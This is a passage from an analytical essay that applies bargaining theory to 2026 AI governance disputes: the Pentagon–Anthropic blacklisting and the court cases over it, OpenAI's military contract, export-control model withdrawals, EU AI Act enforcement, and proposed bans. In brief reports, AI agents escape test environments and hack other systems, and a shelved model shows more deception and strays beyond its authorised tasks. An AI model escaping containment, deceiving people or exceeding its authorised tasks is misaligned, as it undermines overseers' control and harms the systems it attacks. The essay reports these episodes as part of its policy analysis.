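In the game of Chicken, this outcome is a crash. Hegseth had set a deadline and named the penalties, and backing down would have made his next threat less believable. A company that could see this should have yielded if the penalties were worse than the new contract term. Anthropic may have thought they weren't. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces an April court order that cites evidence that the refusal had helped the company financially. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media saw them as heroes, and that their app was second in the App Store. But Anthropic puts the damage at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to play down the harm when speaking to customers in March and to emphasise it later in court, so the actual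 damage is hard to judge. It may also have been willing to accept heavy losses to keep its two exceptions.

Like the chain store with rivals in 20 towns, the department had other suppliers to think about. If it had given Anthropic an exception after the deadline, other developers could have asked for their own. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the day the deadline passed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which allows use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says the agreement still protects three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The department can use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software on them, and its engineers and safety researchers stay involved.

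Three days later, OpenAI and the department added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This is close to the example Amodei had used. So less than a week after Anthropic's refusal, the department had given OpenAI a written limit similar to the one it was punishing Anthropic for requesting. If the two limits are equivalent, a deal with Anthropic was possible, and the deadline helped prevent it.

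The two companies' limits may not be equivalent. OpenAI's clause covers only intentional surveillance and refers to existing law, and its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses even if they were lawful. The Intercept (2026) also objects that OpenAI has offered no proof that its limits hold. On this reading, the two sides were arguing about who has the final say, which is harder to compromise on than a list of permitted uses.

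The outcome is still open because two courts have ruled differently. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She called the government's record "slim" and struck down one of two parallel designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority thought the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also thought that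 weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if a court cancels the designation, it can't easily bring back customers who left in the meantime.

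The majority's fear would apply to almost any AI supplier, because the developer of a cloud model, unlike a company that sells the army a lorry, can alter its product at any time after the sale. OpenAI has a similar power, since its contract leaves it full discretion over its safety software. The department evidently tolerated that power in a company that had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes".

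### The testing framework and the export order

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't create a licensing requirement. According to Just Security, the administration could lawfully have imposed one only under an existing law or a new act of Congress, and the order doesn't invoke an existing law.

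On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Export controls limit what foreigners may receive, but a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model for everyone.

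Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the export order may have deterred it from resisting, as the chain store's price wars are meant to deter later entrants. The government may also have had separate security concerns about GPT-5.6, in which case OpenAI might have agreed even without Anthropic's example.

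Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats both episodes as proof that the order had created involuntary licensing. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticizes company-by-company interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

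Only 47 days separated the release of Fable 5 from that of GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, so the government took away about two fifths of that interval with the 19-day withdrawal. Holding every developer's models for 30 days would delay all releases equally and keep the gaps between them the same, but if the government can hold one company's model for a month and let another release on time, it can decide which company leads.

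The export order was quickly reversible, which fits the incremental view. The distribution of power fits it much less well, because the administration could act at once while the other side could only comply, sue or wait. The administration also didn't need an ultimatum, because it could impose the result itself.

Secrecy also gives the government less reason for restraint. If nobody outside the talks knows the terms, other developers can't tell whether the government treated one of them unfairly, and the government faces few consequences if it did. Anthropic was also in its second major dispute with the administration in four months. No public evidence shows that the March designation influenced the June order, but a company in Anthropic's position would have to wonder whether it did.

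### The European Commission

The European Commission has published its penalties in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Next Web describes these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

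A company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, could be fined at most €1.5 billion, or 15 percent of its annual European sales. It might choose to pay if complying would cost more. The power to bar the company from the European market gives the Commission much more leverage, because the company would lose €10 billion a year in sales, but Europeans would also lose the product.

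The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, published by The Next Web in October.

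The penalties are a kind of commitment, because the Commission would lose credibility if it never applied them. But they should do less damage than Hegseth's deadline, because they apply to every provider, the fine is capped, and the companies knew the rules in advance. The April 2025 reply to Kokotajlo argued that a measured penalty could keep a collision small, and a capped fine is a real example of such a penalty.

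The research exemption could determine how much the law affects control over AI. A developer can use an unreleased model to extend its lead, and if the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about the model until the developer offered it to Europeans. The companies would benefit from a broad reading of the exemption. A dispute over it could be long, and models would keep improving during it.

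### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception in the tests and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

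OpenAI made this decision itself, and had to weigh the revenue from a new model against the harm it might do and the lawsuits or regulation that could follow. Little is public about who argued for what inside the company. The standard may have helped the safety staff, since it is easier to hold back a product that fails a test everyone accepted beforehand than to ask for a delay close to launch.

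A company standard is not an aggressive commitment, because it burdens only the company that adopts it and nobody else has to yield. It is also fairly weak, because the managers who adopted it can usually change it. In this case OpenAI followed its standard, and the delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

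A developer can quickly reverse a decision to shelve a model, but a release is harder to undo. Even if the developer keeps the weights, customers build products on the model and other people learn what it can do. A shelved model may still be useful inside the company, however. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating in November whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to the Axios report on employees' fears, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Withholding a model can therefore protect the public from one kind of harm without resolving the question of recursive self-improvement.

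Holding back is also easier if rivals do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to test each other's models, but it collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, blames a structural trap that he thinks no voluntary safety agreement can escape, though one failed deal can't establish that. The deal would have required each company to show its weaknesses to a close competitor. Testing one model at a time, as in Schelling's instalments, might have made that easier to accept.

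### Proposals for one large bargain

Some politicians want to replace these separate disputes with a single settlement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

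If Congress passed it, one vote would settle much of what the five cases left open. American companies could no longer decide whether to build such systems, and there would be less reason to fight over their contract clauses. The law would bind the United States without threatening anyone, so it would not be an aggressive commitment.

A pause could still shift power abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four months behind the leading American models when it came out. If Chinese developers kept their pace while the Americans stopped, a Chinese company might take the lead after about four months, or later if the Chinese developers slowed down without American models to learn from. A pause is therefore much safer as part of an agreement with China. A later Congress could also repeal the law, and if developers had kept buying chips during the pause, progress might then jump, as Christiano warned.

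In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target something close to the closed loop that Narayanan wants regulated, and it would affect only a handful of companies. But Congress would have to define how much AI help counts as self-improvement, and METR couldn't measure the acceleration at Anthropic precisely even from inside the company. If nobody could measure the limit, the parties would argue over compliance, as happened in a milder form with the AGI clause.

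Britain has proposed an agreement that would include more countries but probably have less effect. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to win support for a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

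If the compact remains a set of principles, it will resemble a small first step more than the Baruch Plan, because governments would give up very little by signing and could easily withdraw. Disclosure and independent checks may be its most useful parts, since later limits on AI development would depend on knowing what developers are doing. If the findings of the experiment on raising stakes apply here, the commitments that follow should be only slightly more demanding.

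A summit's date is also known in advance, which gives governments that want to shape the text a reason to announce early what they will never accept, as Baruch did over the veto. This would do limited damage as long as the compact requires little, but more if the governments tried to settle everything in 2027.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who could decide or block | What was at stake | Revised or reversed | Hard commitments |
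|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Both companies | Rights to OpenAI's models; a $135 billion stake | New terms in October 2025 and April 2026 | Threats, but no binding ones |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | The department, Anthropic and the courts | Limits on military use; Anthropic's government business | Courts split over two designations | An ultimatum, which Anthropic refused and the government carried out |
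| Testing framework and export order | The Trump administration | Release of the strongest models | Models returned after 19 days | None known |
| European Commission | The Commission and the courts | Access to the European market; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | No decision yet | Penalties set by law |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release of one model | Successor released in November | OpenAI's own safety standard |
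| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Congress and the president | Whether American companies may build superintelligence | Congress could repeal it | Would bind the United States |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 governments | Human oversight and disclosure | Signatories could probably withdraw | None so far |

In the five cases so far, few parties had the power to change an outcome: Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Trump administration, the European Commission and the courts. OpenAI took part in all five, if its rival contract with the Pentagon counts, and Anthropic in three. Customers, workers and other governments had at most an indirect influence. The cases support the incremental view's prediction of many small bargains much better than its prediction that many actors would take part in them.

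The parties often revised their terms. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a major agreement after six months, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs after three days, and the Commerce Department let Anthropic's models return after less than three weeks. The dispute that began with an ultimatum lasted the longest and was still in court nine months later.

Only that dispute, one of the five cases, contained a clear aggressive commitment, and it hurt both sides. Even if the five were a random sample of all bargains over AI, the true share with such a commitment could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 72 percent. Some parties may have had reasons other than reputation not to issue an ultimatum. Microsoft owned part of the company it might have sued, the Commerce Department could give an order instead, and OpenAI was dealing with itself.

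The cases are also far from a random sample, because outsiders can study only bargains that somebody announces, leaks or takes to court. Suppose 10 out of 100 bargains involve an ultimatum, and the public hears about half of those but only 5 percent of the rest. It will hear about five bargains with an ultimatum and four or five without, and will think aggressive commitments are about five times as common as they are. Palazzolo's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* describes large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers, but routine renewals attract little attention, and there must be many such talks that no journalist hears about.

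The table could also be biased the other way, because threats that work may go unreported. A company that gives in before the deadline has little reason to disclose the threat, and the official who made it may prefer to keep quiet. For example, if OpenAI received a private warning before it restricted GPT-5.6, the table would be missing a second ultimatum.

None of the five cases is a decisive encounter between governments, or between people and an AI system with goals of its own, because no such encounter has happened. If one were coming, the years before it would probably still include contract renewals, lawsuits and regulatory investigations, so these cases are much better evidence about how companies and officials bargain now than about whether a final confrontation is coming.
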